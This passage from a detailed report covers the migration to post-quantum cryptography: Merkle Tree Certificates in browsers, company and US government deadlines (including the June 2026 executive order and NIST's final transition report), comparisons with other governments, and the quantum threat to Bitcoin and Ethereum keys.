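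The browser downloads recent signed heads in the background, before it visits any site. When it connects, the server sends its certificate and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The browser combines them step by step, and if the result matches a head it already has, the certificate is genuine.

This proof stays short because doubling the number of certificates adds only one hash. A tree of about eight million certificates has 23 levels, so at 32 bytes per hash the proof is 736 bytes. The separate log signatures are no longer needed either, since an authority can't issue a certificate without putting it in the public tree.

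With a Merkle Tree Certificate, a server sends a 736-byte proof, its own public key and a signature on the conversation, which total 4,468 bytes with ML-DSA-44. This is less than a third of the 14,724 bytes for ordinary certificates with post-quantum signatures, but ten times as much as today's elliptic-curve keys and signatures. *Google's Merkle Tree (MTC) Gambit to Quantum-Proof HTTPS* (2026), an article on the PostQuantum site, gives 736 bytes as the new total, but that matches the proof alone. Let's Encrypt calls the new connection smaller than today's, which seems too optimistic given its own figures. Leaving out the intermediate certificate would save some other data, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

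A browser that has been offline for a while won't have the latest heads, so servers will keep a second, larger certificate that works without them. How often servers need the larger certificate is important because certificates in the experiment last only seven days.

Chrome and Cloudflare have been testing the design on real traffic. Valenta's *MTC experiment early results* describes a trial with 1,000 websites and half the users of a test version of Chrome. The median connection took 105 milliseconds to set up, compared with 116 for ordinary certificates. Only about 1 per cent of browsers had out-of-date tree heads.

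These results show that the tree works, but the test used today's small signatures, and an ordinary certificate backed up each new one. Valenta expected an even wider gap with post-quantum signatures, which is plausible if the comparison is with connections that carry 14 kilobytes of those signatures. But the server would have to send about 3.6 kilobytes more than it did in the test, so the 9 per cent gain in speed over today's connections might disappear.

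Websites do not yet give ordinary visitors post-quantum certificates. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) rules out adding ordinary certificates with post-quantum signatures to Chrome's list of trusted authorities for now. Chrome plans to start issuing public Merkle Tree Certificates in the first quarter of 2027, with help from companies that already run certificate logs. It intends to admit other authorities in the third quarter.

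Let's Encrypt plans a test service for late 2026 and a production-ready one in 2027. Its decision matters because it issued 54.4 per cent of all public certificates in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Let's Encrypt Commits to Merkle Tree Certificates for Post-Quantum HTTPS* (2026). The technical description, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), has authors from Google, Apple and Cloudflare, as well as Filippo Valsorda, but it is still a draft. If its details change late, everyone's dates could slip.

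### Switching off the old algorithms

A site with a post-quantum certificate is still vulnerable to a downgrade attack as long as browsers accept old certificates. An attacker with a quantum computer could break the key of any older authority that the browser trusts, even one the site never used, then issue a false certificate in the site's name and present it instead of the real one.

Browsers can't simply refuse old certificates, because most of the web would stop working. Benjamin and DeBlasio (2026), in *Post-Quantum HTTPS Authentication Roadmap*, propose four stages for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome:

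1. The browser accepts post-quantum certificates alongside the old ones. This gives no protection yet.
2. A site can tell browsers to accept only post-quantum certificates from it in future.
3. The browser stops trusting every authority that signs with an old algorithm, but still accepts old keys belonging to websites.
4. The browser refuses old keys entirely.

The second stage is a stopgap. A browser stores a site's instruction only after visiting the site, so the first visit stays exposed unless the site is on a list built into the browser. That list can't hold the whole web. A site operator who makes a mistake could also lock out visitors for weeks, until the instruction expires or their browsers receive an update.

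The third stage would protect far more people, and it should be possible long before every site is ready, because there are only hundreds of certificate authorities and most websites already renew their certificates automatically. An authority could put a post-quantum signature on a certificate for a site's existing elliptic-curve key without the owner doing anything. An attacker could still impersonate that site by breaking its key. But nobody could forge a certificate for a site that had moved to a post-quantum key, provided its owner had stopped requesting certificates with post-quantum signatures for the old key.

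Benjamin and DeBlasio expect the fourth stage to take "a very, very long time", so parts of the web will still use old cryptography in 2029, even if Google and Cloudflare both meet their targets. A realistic aim for that year is the third stage, which would let careful site owners protect themselves without waiting for everyone else.

After the old algorithms are turned off, Cloudflare advises replacing all passwords and access tokens, which programs use like passwords, that were sent over vulnerable connections. People and programs have been sending these secrets for years, and someone who recorded the connections could read them after Q-Day and log in without forging anything. The replacements need to wait until the old algorithms are off because a new password sent over an old connection would be exposed as well.

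### Cloudflare's milestones

| Date | Milestone | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Post-quantum signatures between Cloudflare and customers' servers | Met in June 2026 |
| Mid-2027 | Post-quantum authentication between visitors and Cloudflare, using Merkle Tree Certificates | Under development |
| Early 2028 | Post-quantum authentication in Cloudflare One, its service for company networks | Encryption available, authentication still to come |
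| 2029 | All products fully post-quantum | Not yet due |

Cloudflare met the first milestone on time by starting with the easiest connection. Valenta and Guthrie explain in *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported* that Cloudflare keeps its connections to a customer's server open and sends many visitors' requests through each, so a few extra kilobytes at the start hardly matter. Cloudflare and the customer also already know each other, so they can exchange their own certificates without waiting for browsers or public authorities.

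Cloudflare's engineers had put off a major update of their TLS software for four years, and the new version enforced a certificate rule that the old one had ignored. Despite weeks of testing and a slow release, the update rejected the certificates of a small number of customers on 10 June, and Cloudflare had to undo the change and fix it. The problem was routine, but Cloudflare has unusual expertise and ran into it on the connection where it had the most control.

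Meeting the milestone means only that customers can now use the new signatures. To do so, they have to create and upload their own certificates, and they stay exposed to downgrade attacks until they remove the old ones. Ahmad and colleagues say Cloudflare plans to detect servers with post-quantum certificates automatically and, for customers who want strict protection, to stop accepting older certificates from those servers.

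The 2027 milestone is much harder because it depends on browsers, authorities and an unfinished standard. In November, Cloudflare's customer guide, *Post-quantum cryptography (PQC)*, listed authentication both for visitors and between Cloudflare's own machines as still under development.

### Google's schedule and the other large providers

Google said in March that Android 17 would include ML-DSA signatures. According to the blog post *Post quantum security* (2026), Android will use them to check that nobody has altered the operating system before it starts. Developers will be able to sign their apps with an old and a new key together. The start-up check is a sensible place to begin because a phone may stay in use for years, and its maker can't easily change the key the phone uses to recognise genuine software.

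Google Cloud's August schedule divides the March deadline into smaller ones. Ivezic (2026), in *Google Cloud Put Dates on Its PQC Migration*, reports that the division plans to finish migrating encryption by the end of 2027, and signatures and key management by the end of 2028. Signatures are due a year after encryption, although Google had just given them priority. Ivezic doesn't consider this a broken promise. Google can change encryption between its own machines as fast as its engineers work, but for public certificates it has to wait for standards bodies and browser makers.

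He also found a claim on a Google Cloud product page that quantum computers could break the public-key cryptography in TLS as soon as 2029. The security post cited there contains only a deadline for replacing cryptography, not a forecast of Q-Day. The page may reflect what some people at Google think, but it is weak evidence that the company has made such a forecast.

Microsoft moved its target from 2033 to 2029 on 30 June. Microsoft (2026) said that a code-breaking quantum computer could arrive sooner than it had expected and that replacing current cryptography would take years of engineering. In one version of its post, the company promises to move "products and services" by 2029, but in another only "critical products and services", so it isn't clear how much has to be ready. Microsoft had already added the new algorithms to Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 in November 2025, according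 to *Post-Quantum Cryptography APIs Now Generally Available on Microsoft Platforms* (Thipsay, 2025).

AWS has not set a year for finishing and promises only to stay ahead of the dates that regulators set. Even so, Ivezic points out that AWS has let customers issue their own ML-DSA certificates since November 2025, while Google Cloud plans the equivalent for 2027.

Measurements of live connections show progress better than schedules do. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google bought in March, reported in May that every Google Cloud API server it tested supported post-quantum key agreement. About 13 per cent of those it tested on AWS did, and it found none on Microsoft's Azure. Because Google owns Wiz, the comparison needs some caution, but others can repeat it by connecting to the same servers.

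Ivezic cites another Wiz result that should worry customers more. Only about 10 per cent of requests to AWS services that already supported the new method used it, because the customers' own programs were out of date. A cloud provider can therefore meet its 2029 target and still have customers whose traffic a quantum computer could read.

### Where the work is slowest

Most of the progress so far has been in browsers and large data centres, where companies update software every few weeks. AWS singles out industrial controllers, vehicles and satellites as a harder case. Manufacturers install the keys these devices trust during production, and often nobody can change them afterwards. A car built in 2026 with an elliptic-curve key for checking updates may still be on the road in 2040. The only sure fix is to build in post-quantum keys from now on and replace the older devices in time.

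According to Ivezic, Google plans to replace some of the security hardware in its own buildings early and the rest when it wears out, and admits that some physical components may not be ready until after 2029.

Companies' private networks are also behind the web. Many companies link their offices with IPsec, an older protocol for encrypted tunnels. A full specification for using ML-KEM with IPsec appeared only in late 2025, about four years after the web had a working method. Cloudflare blames part of the delay on the IPsec community's interest in quantum key distribution, which exchanges keys using quantum signals and needs special hardware and a dedicated link. In the meantime, some manufacturers developed their own versions. In April 2026, Cloudflare's tunnels worked with equipment from Cisco and Fortinet, but not yet with Palo Alto Networks' earlier design. IPsec still had no standard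 for post-quantum authentication, so companies couldn't complete the move.

DNSSEC is the system of signatures for the records that translate domain names into addresses. Post-quantum signatures have had much less testing in DNSSEC than ML-KEM has had on the web. Cloudflare's public lookup service can now check ML-DSA-44 signatures. In *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC*, Neuteboom and Westerbaan call this a first step.

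Ivezic advises companies not to wait for the public web before upgrading their internal connections. A company that issues its own certificates can use ML-DSA as soon as its software supports it, and doesn't need Merkle Tree Certificates. Google planned to support these private ML-DSA certificates in Chrome during 2026.

But many companies don't know where to start. Microsoft reports that most organisations can't say where all their cryptography is, because it sits inside old applications, network equipment and products from other firms. Microsoft considers finding every use of an old algorithm much harder than choosing a new one.

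Companies have the least control over their suppliers' part of the move. Even after a company replaces all its own keys, an attacker could stop its work by shutting down or taking over its bank, its electricity company or one of its software makers. Cloudflare recommends that companies assess now what would happen if each important supplier didn't upgrade to post-quantum cryptography, and make support for it a condition of every new purchase.

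## The US executive order of June 2026 and other government deadlines

On 22 June 2026, twelve weeks after the two papers appeared, President Trump ordered US civilian agencies to replace vulnerable encryption in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and vulnerable signatures by the end of 2031. The government's earlier general target of 2035 still applies to all other systems. Both new dates are later than the 2029 deadlines that Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft have set themselves.

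The Federal Register, the government's official gazette, published the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) as Executive Order 14412, and NIST also uses that number. The copy on the White House website has the same provisions but is numbered 14409, which is why some news reports use that number.

### The dates before June

The 2035 target goes back to National Security Memorandum 10, which President Biden signed in May 2022. Later that year, Congress required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make agencies choose which systems to migrate first and write migration plans.

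NIST, whose cryptographic standards bind federal agencies, then proposed dates for retiring the old algorithms. Its draft of November 2024 would have deprecated them after 2030, meaning that agencies could keep using them at their own risk, and disallowed their use after 2035. Regenscheid (2026), one of the NIST researchers responsible for the draft, was still presenting those dates in March 2026.

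The 2030 date applied only to keys rated at 112 bits of security, such as RSA-2048, which NIST planned to deprecate. Keys rated at 128 bits or more, including those on the curve P-256, would have stayed fully approved until the end of 2035. These details come from a copy of the draft's table for digital signatures that was circulated by NAESB, a standards body for the North American energy industry.

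These ratings apply only to attacks by ordinary computers. A quantum computer would break P-256 more easily than RSA-2048, so an agency that switched from RSA-2048 to P-256 to satisfy the draft would have made its signatures easier for one to forge.

NIST corrected this in the final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published on 27 October. The final version deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). The date for disallowing them remains 2035. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) explains that NIST left five years between the two stages to give lower-risk systems and older technology more time.

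Military and intelligence systems, which the government calls national security systems, follow a separate schedule set by the NSA. The 2022 version, CNSA 2.0, required them to use only the new algorithms by dates between 2030 and 2033, depending on the type of equipment. Software signing was among the uses with a 2030 deadline.

### What the order requires

Trump's order covers two groups of civilian systems. "High value assets" are systems and information that agencies have formally designated as especially important. Under a federal rating scheme, "high impact systems" are those where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do severe or catastrophic harm. The order exempts national security systems, but the Department of War published its own strategy the day after the order was issued, with milestones in 2030 and 2031 for all its systems.

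Most of the order's other provisions set deadlines for officials:

| Task | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies name an official to lead the migration | 22 July 2026 | Deadline passed |
| OMB issues guidance | 20 September 2026 | Issued on 24 June |
| Agencies submit migration plans | 22 October 2026 (set by OMB) | Deadline passed |
| NIST begins a pilot migration of some of its own systems | 19 December 2026 | Not yet due |
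| NIST speeds up its tests of cryptographic products | 19 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| NSA reports on national security systems | 19 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Purchasing council proposes a rule for contractors | 19 December 2026 | Apparently not yet published |
| Cybersecurity agency explains how to list the cryptography in a product | 19 March 2027 | Not yet due |
| NIST completes its pilot | 31 December 2027 | Not yet due |

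Agencies need cryptographic modules that have passed product tests in a government-run validation programme, so a manufacturer may finish its ML-KEM software months before an agency is allowed to rely on it.

OMB issued its guidance in two days, though it had 90, so officials must have written it alongside the order. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) goes somewhat further than the order. Russell Vought, the head of OMB, told agencies to remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030. He also added a third group of systems to the two in the order, covering any others that hold highly sensitive data or are particularly exposed to a quantum attack. Agencies should include login systems that depend on public-key cryptography, and data that will still be sensitive in 2030.

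He divided the work into five phases. Agencies make inventories and plans in 2026 and 2027, run pilots and migrate a few systems in 2027 and 2028, and replace key establishment in the priority systems between 2028 and 2030. They replace signatures in those systems in 2031 and finish everything else by 2035.

Vought required agencies to align their plans with NIST's transition report, but the plans were due five days before NIST published the final version. Agencies that relied on the draft may have planned to keep P-256 signatures for years longer than NIST now recommends. Vought described the plans as documents that would mature over time, so agencies that notice the change can correct theirs.

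The order affects private companies through federal purchasing. The council that writes the purchasing rules has until 19 December to propose that "covered contractors" comply with NIST's cryptographic standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The order doesn't define which contractors it covers. The contractor deadline has no exception for digital signatures, so contractors could have to switch them earlier than the agencies they work for. The proposed rule must go through public comment before it binds anyone.

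### Why signatures come a year later

Neither the order nor the main part of Vought's memo explains the extra year. The most likely reason is "harvest now, decrypt later", which the order mentions in its first paragraph and which threatens encryption but not signatures. According to Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, NIST gives the same reason for replacing key establishment first where data is very sensitive or must stay secret for a long time. Moving the key establishment deadline from 2035 to 2030 shortens the period in which an eavesdropper could usefully record traffic from these systems by up to five years.

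Government signatures are also difficult to replace. Federal employees carry identity cards that open doors and log them in to computers. A new kind of signature works only if the card, the door reader and the system behind them all accept it. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and much of the government's purchasing, began working on this in the summer. Kelley (2026), in *GSA begins quantum security efforts for digital and physical systems*, reports that the agency was updating the framework for digital identity and expanding its tests of physical security equipment.

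Google and Cloudflare now give authentication priority, but they differ from the government mainly in expecting to finish sooner and in having started on signatures earlier. Like the government, Google's cloud division plans to finish signatures a year after encryption, though both of its dates are three years earlier.

Vought's phases could encourage agencies to start late on signatures. He set aside three years for key establishment and only one, 2031, for signatures, although Cloudflare expects authentication to take years. An agency that waited until January 2031 to start on signatures would probably miss its deadline. His instruction to prioritise login systems is a reason to begin sooner, and agencies could do so during the pilots in 2027 and 2028.

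The harm from being late depends on when Q-Day comes. If a code-breaking quantum computer first worked at the end of 2030, its owner could forge signatures on the priority systems for up to a year and on some other systems for up to five years. If it worked in 2029, as some experts told Aaronson it might, even an agency that met both deadlines would be too late to protect the priority systems.

### Whether agencies can meet the dates

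NIST researchers wrote that the deadlines "leave little margin" and that agencies would need help from technology suppliers, standards bodies and the operators of shared infrastructure. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, adds that earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years. At that pace, a change that began with NIST's standards in August 2024 would finish between 2034 and 2044, so the general target of 2035 is near the fast end of the range. The priority systems have a little over six years for key establishment, which is feasible only because they are a small share of all the systems that must change.

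GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), an October report by Congress's audit office, found that none of the 24 large agencies it examined had fully carried out three kinds of preparation that OMB had already asked for. Agencies lacked people who understood cryptography and plans for testing the new algorithms. They also had no reliable process for finding where they used cryptography or estimating what switching to the new algorithms would cost.

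Those findings predate the order, so they don't assess how agencies responded to it. GAO completed a confidential version of its report in September 2025 and then spent a year preparing a public version with the White House's cyber office. Its evidence about Q-Day comes partly from a December 2024 survey of 32 experts, almost certainly the one by Mosca and Piani, who reported a higher probability of Q-Day the following year. GAO's statement that some experts expect a code-breaking machine in 10 to 20 years therefore does not reflect the March papers.

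The weaknesses GAO found could still delay the work. Vought wrote that agencies had already used their inventories to identify old systems that would be too difficult or expensive to migrate, but GAO had found that agencies lacked adequate processes for making such inventories. If an agency doesn't know that a payroll server signs its records with RSA, it won't put the server in its plan. The order addresses this problem with guidance, due in March, that should let software list the cryptography in a product automatically. But the guidance will arrive five months after the deadline for agencies' plans.

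GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. Twelve agencies agreed, two agreed in part, and seven neither agreed nor disagreed. One rejected three of the four it received. GAO stood by all 89 recommendations.

The order provides no funding, and its provisions are "subject to the availability of appropriations". In July 2024 the White House estimated that migrating civilian systems would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. Under the new deadlines, agencies have to find some of that money sooner, within four or five years.

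The administration plans to save money by combining the work with other upgrades. Under the order, officials are to look for savings through shared purchasing, joint training and the move to cloud services, and Vought told agencies to change the cryptography when they are already replacing hardware. This works well for a server that an agency planned to replace in 2029, but if equipment would otherwise have lasted until 2034, the agency must pay to replace it early or miss the deadline. Vought wants agencies to start by replacing or shutting down systems that can't run the new algorithms, but he didn't explain who would pay.

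The order also leaves out most of the systems that people outside government depend on. Agencies must help the owners of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure write migration plans, but those owners get no deadline. A power company could plan to finish in 2040 without breaching the order. The best defence of this approach is that federal purchasing can change the wider market. A manufacturer that adds ML-KEM to a router for the government will probably sell the same router to everyone else. But a water company that installed its router in 2020 would still have to replace it, so the planning help would have to lead owners to spend money on new equipment.

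### Whether the two papers led to the order

The documents don't show that the March papers led Trump to sign the order, despite the timing. The order doesn't mention Google or Oratomic, and it gives no resource estimate or date for Q-Day. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), refers only to "the reality of the accelerating quantum industry". In the body of his memo, Vought wrote that steady advances might produce a code-breaking quantum computer "in the coming decade", but he didn't say which advances he meant.

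OMB had also been preparing its guidance for about a year, and reporters had described a draft in July 2025, eight months before Google and Oratomic published their papers, according to Washington Technology's *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (2026). That draft already required agencies to make inventories. Congress had ordered such guidance in 2022, so OMB would have had to issue some even if nobody had improved on the old estimates.

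The public account of the 2025 draft doesn't show whether it already included the 2030 deadline for the priority systems. If it did, the papers can't have caused that choice, but they might have played a part if officials added the date in the spring of 2026, since both teams had briefed officials before publication. The NSA had already used 2030 in 2022, and in 2024 NIST had proposed it as the date for deprecating some keys.

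NIST's reason for deprecating P-256 in 2030 is similarly unclear. The decision fits Google's finding that breaking elliptic curves takes a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA-2048. But the order sets one date for key establishment whichever old algorithm an agency uses, which would have given NIST a reason to treat the two alike even without Google's result.

A companion order, number 14413, supports the development of quantum computing, the technology that creates the risk. Vought's memo describes its expected benefits for medicines and new materials. The two policies are compatible if agencies replace their current cryptography before anyone builds a quantum computer large enough to break it.

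### Other governments

Coker writes that Canada, Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for protecting critical government systems. Their plans differ more than this suggests, because governments attach different tasks to their dates. British guidance from March 2025, for example, set a 2028 deadline for finding vulnerable systems and finishing a plan, and a 2031 deadline for the most important migrations.

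The table sets the American dates of June 2026 beside those that the other governments published in 2025:

| Government | Planning | Priority systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, civilian agencies | October 2026 | End of 2030 for key establishment, end of 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| European Union | End of 2026 | End of 2030 | End of 2035, as far as feasible |
| United Kingdom | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
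| Australia | End of 2026 | Work begins by the end of 2028 | End of 2030 |

Australia's timetable is the strictest because it has no later date for ordinary systems. It asks organisations to stop using RSA and elliptic curves altogether by the end of 2030, five years before NIST would disallow them in the United States. The American order brought the deadlines for priority systems roughly into line with those in Europe and Britain, which also set dates for priority systems several years earlier than for other systems.

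These dates are not all equally binding. The American ones are instructions to federal agencies, while the EU's come from a roadmap that member states agreed on and must carry out themselves. Britain's are guidance from its National Cyber Security Centre, aimed mainly at large organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. A company that sells equipment in all four markets will probably plan for the earliest date its customers enforce, regardless of each country's general target.

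Governments also have to agree on which algorithms to use. Trump's order instructs the State Department to encourage other countries to adopt the ones NIST has standardised, so that equipment from different countries can work together. China began its own international call for post-quantum algorithms in February 2025. If China chooses different ones, manufacturers may have to support both sets, and testing both would add to the work governments want finished by the early 2030s.

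## Bitcoin, Ethereum and other cryptocurrencies

Most of the paper by Babbush and colleagues is about cryptocurrencies, for two reasons. First, blockchains, the shared public ledgers that record who owns which coins, mostly rely on 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, and breaking these takes a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA-2048. Second, a payment made with a forged signature can't be reversed. A bank has safeguards besides signatures, and it can often reverse a forged transfer if it discovers one. On a blockchain, the signature is usually the only proof of ownership, so the network can't distinguish a coin's owner from a thief who has computed the private key.

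### Three classes of attack

Babbush and colleagues classify attacks mainly by how long the attacker has to work. An "on-spend" attack targets a payment in transit. The attacker has to find the private key after the payment reveals the public key and before the network records the payment. An "at-rest" attack targets a key that has been public for a long time, so the attacker can work on it for days or years.

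An "on-setup" attack targets the fixed public numbers that some systems for private or high-volume payments rely on, rather than any one person's key. The systems' designers computed these numbers from a secret, which they then deleted. A quantum computer could recover the secret in a single computation. Anyone who obtained it could then cheat the system with an ordinary computer for as long as the numbers stayed in use.

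| Class | Time available | Fast-clock machines | Slow-clock machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-spend | Less than a second to minutes | A threat to Bitcoin, but at first hardly to quicker networks | Too slow |
| At-rest | Days to years | A threat | A threat |
| On-setup | Until someone replaces the numbers | A threat | A threat |

Google estimates that a machine that has done half the work in advance would need nine minutes per key, which is close to the ten minutes Bitcoin takes on average to record a new block of payments. Ethereum takes about 12 seconds and Solana, another large blockchain, about 400 milliseconds. An early fast-clock machine would be 45 times too slow for Ethereum and more than 1,000 times too slow for Solana. Oratomic's fastest design needs about ten days per key, so it couldn't intercept payments on any of them.

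Bitcoin's blocks arrive at random, so the average interval doesn't determine whether a given payment is safe. The chance that no block arrives for *t* minutes is *e*<sup>−*t*/10</sup>, which for nine minutes is just under 41 per cent. Babbush and colleagues give this as the thief's chance of success if the thief sees the payment at once and no other payments are queuing. Their figure is less than 3 per cent for Litecoin, which adds a block every two and a half minutes, and less than one in 8,000 for Dogecoin, which adds one every minute. Payments can wait much longer when the network is busy. A machine with twice as many qubits would need half the time, which would raise the thief's chance with Bitcoin to about 64 per cent.

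### How many bitcoins are exposed

Bitcoin's ledger doesn't always show an owner's public key. In 2009, Bitcoin's first year, the software often wrote the key itself into the ledger, in a format called pay-to-public-key. Later formats record only a hash of the key, which even a quantum computer couldn't feasibly reverse. But the owner reveals the key when spending, so any coins left at the same address, or sent there afterwards, are open to an at-rest attack.

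Taproot, a format that Bitcoin adopted in 2021, puts a public key on the ledger again. Babbush and colleagues call this a security regression. Taproot accounted for more than a fifth of Bitcoin transactions in 2025, so the problem also affects newer coins.

Published counts of vulnerable bitcoin differ because they measure different things. The values below use bitcoin's 5 December price of $44,392, which followed an 11 per cent fall in a day (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin Developers Expect Hash-Based Signature Drafts by January 2027*, 2026).

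| What the figure counts | Bitcoin | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coins in pay-to-public-key outputs | Over 1.7 million | $75 billion |
| Coins with exposed keys whose owners have spent nothing for five years | About 2.3 million | $102 billion |
| All coins with exposed keys, including reused addresses and Taproot | About 6.9 million | $306 billion |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. According to *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026), over 34 per cent of all bitcoin had exposed keys in March. With about 20 million coins in existence, that agrees well with Google's figure of 6.9 million.

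Most owners in the largest count can protect themselves by moving their coins. Some of the biggest exposed addresses are linked to Binance, Robinhood and Bitfinex, exchanges that are still operating. The pay-to-public-key coins are harder to protect because most have not moved since 2009, and people generally assume that the owners have lost their keys. About a million of these coins probably belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified creator.

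### Mining and other things not at risk

Babbush and colleagues argue that quantum computers could not take over Bitcoin mining for at least the next several decades, although many people believe they could. Miners compete to add blocks by trying numbers until one produces a sufficiently small hash, and Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, could in theory speed this up. But even if a quantum computer could calculate a hash in a single one-microsecond cycle, it would only match an ordinary machine making a quarter of a trillion attempts per second. The S19 Pro, a popular mining machine, makes 110 trillion. Under realistic assumptions, the quantum miner would be more than ten billion times slower still.

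Thefts could harm mining indirectly. If they made Bitcoin's price collapse, some miners would switch off their machines. Blocks would then arrive more slowly until the network adjusted the mining difficulty, which it does about every two weeks. Payments would wait longer for confirmation with their public keys exposed.

Bitcoin itself has no setup numbers to attack. Coins whose public key is hidden behind a hash are safe from at-rest attacks as long as the owner has never revealed that key by spending from the address, using the same key on another blockchain or sharing it with an app.

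### Ethereum's wider exposure

Ethereum's quick payments protect it from early on-spend attacks, but it has more keys that stay exposed. Its users tend to keep one account for years, and the first payment from an ordinary account reveals its public key permanently. Among the 1,000 richest accounts, those with exposed keys hold about 20.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency.

Ethereum also runs smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money according to rules that, in many cases, an administrator's key can change. These keys control about $200 billion in stablecoins (tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar) and other tokens that represent outside assets. An administrator's account may hold almost no money, so a list of rich accounts would miss some of the keys that could do the most damage if stolen.

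Validators, who vote on which blocks are valid, have deposited another 37 million ether. Their signatures use a larger curve than Bitcoin's, but Babbush and colleagues expect the first code-breaking quantum computers to be able to break that too. Ethereum also has a setup weakness in how it checks data from the faster networks built on top of it. Google's team estimates that this weakness puts about 15 million ether at risk.

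The number of validators, about a million, gives some protection. Babbush and colleagues estimate that 20 fast-clock machines would need more than nine months to break the keys of two-thirds of them, the share needed to approve false versions of the ledger. But a few large companies manage many of the validators, so an attacker might not need to break so many separate keys. Babbush and colleagues also estimate that one fast-clock machine could break the keys of the 1,000 richest accounts in under nine days. Both estimates seem to assume about 12 minutes per key, which leaves out the half of the work done in advance. At the full 23 minutes per key, the 1,000 accounts would take about 16 days.

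### What owners can do, and what only the network can do

The simplest defence is to use each address once and avoid formats that reveal the public key. Owners can start doing this today, and if they are careful, it fully protects their coins from slow-clock machines. It does not protect payments in transit. Exchanges also have reasons to reuse addresses, because a fixed address is easier for customers to recognise and helps an exchange prove how much money it holds.

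Owners can also send a payment privately to a miner instead of announcing it to the whole network. The public key then stays hidden until the payment is in a block. But the owner has to trust the miner, and if the network drops that block in favour of a competing one, the key is exposed and the payment is no longer recorded. Ethereum has well-developed services for this, although it needs them less than Bitcoin does.

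Only post-quantum signatures solve the whole problem, and some smaller blockchains already use them. The Quantum Resistant Ledger has had them since its launch in 2018. Algorand launched with elliptic curves and processed its first payment secured by post-quantum cryptography in 2025, but the votes that keep its ledger consistent still rely on elliptic curves.

Quantum-resistant signatures are much larger than the ones Bitcoin uses now. A Bitcoin signature takes 64 to 73 bytes, while the Falcon signatures on Algorand take about 1,280. If Bitcoin kept its blocks the same size, fewer payments would fit into each one. Larger blocks would make it harder to run a full copy of the ledger, and many users fear that fewer people would then control the network. A dispute over block size split Bitcoin in August 2017 and created a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash.

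Owners would then have to move their coins to new addresses. At Bitcoin's current capacity, this would take several months even if the network processed no other payments.

### Bitcoin's proposals in December 2026

On 3 December nine Bitcoin developers announced in *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields and colleagues, 2026) that post-quantum signatures were now their top priority. They promised draft proposals by the end of January 2027, which will include a signature scheme, the changes needed for Bitcoin to use it, and at least one new type of output to hold coins. The developers signed as individuals and left adoption to Bitcoin's users. Nobody has set a date for the change to take effect.

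The immediate cause was the US government's announcement the day before about weaknesses that AI companies had found in current cryptography. Poinsot and colleagues wrote that they had no inside information and knew of no concrete attack, but they had some reason to worry about Bitcoin in particular. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several methods, including some used in cryptocurrencies, though it did not say that anyone had broken them. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Cloudflare head Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

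If an ordinary computer can exploit the weakness against Bitcoin's curve, the distinction between fast-clock and slow-clock quantum computers will matter much less. New signature schemes that don't rely on elliptic curves would help in either case.

Within days, ten developers outlined a design that combines a post-quantum scheme called SHRINCS with an option to use P-521, a larger elliptic curve, according to CoinLab's *Bitcoin devs propose SHRINCS and P-521 to upgrade signatures* (2026). P-521 would probably gain little time against quantum computers, since Babbush and colleagues expect that curves four times as long may be broken soon after 256-bit curves. The option makes more sense as a precaution against the newly found weaknesses. The NSA likewise suggests larger versions of old algorithms as a stopgap in its guidance.

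Two earlier drafts deal with other parts of the problem. BIP-360 (Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 360) would create a type of output with most of Taproot's features but no exposed public key. BIP-361, the proposal by Lopp and colleagues, would set deadlines for moving off the old signatures once a post-quantum output exists. About three years after it took effect, users could no longer send coins to vulnerable addresses. Two years later, an old signature alone would no longer be enough to spend coins.

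Those five years are a long time compared with the forecasts of Q-Day. If Bitcoin's users adopted BIP-361 at the start of 2028, which would be quick by Bitcoin's standards, the final restriction would begin in early 2033. Owners could move their coins much sooner, but anyone who waited for the deadline would be relying on Q-Day coming later than that.

Bitcoin has no management that could speed this up. Developers can write new software, but miners, exchanges, wallet makers and the people who run copies of the ledger all have to adopt it. If a large group refuses, the currency can split in two, as it did in 2017.

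### Ethereum's plan

Ethereum has a central organisation, the Ethereum Foundation, which can't impose changes but pays for research and coordinates developers. Babbush and colleagues expect this to make Ethereum's migration faster than Bitcoin's. Their judgement isn't entirely independent, because one of them, Justin Drake, works for the foundation, but the events of 2026 support it.

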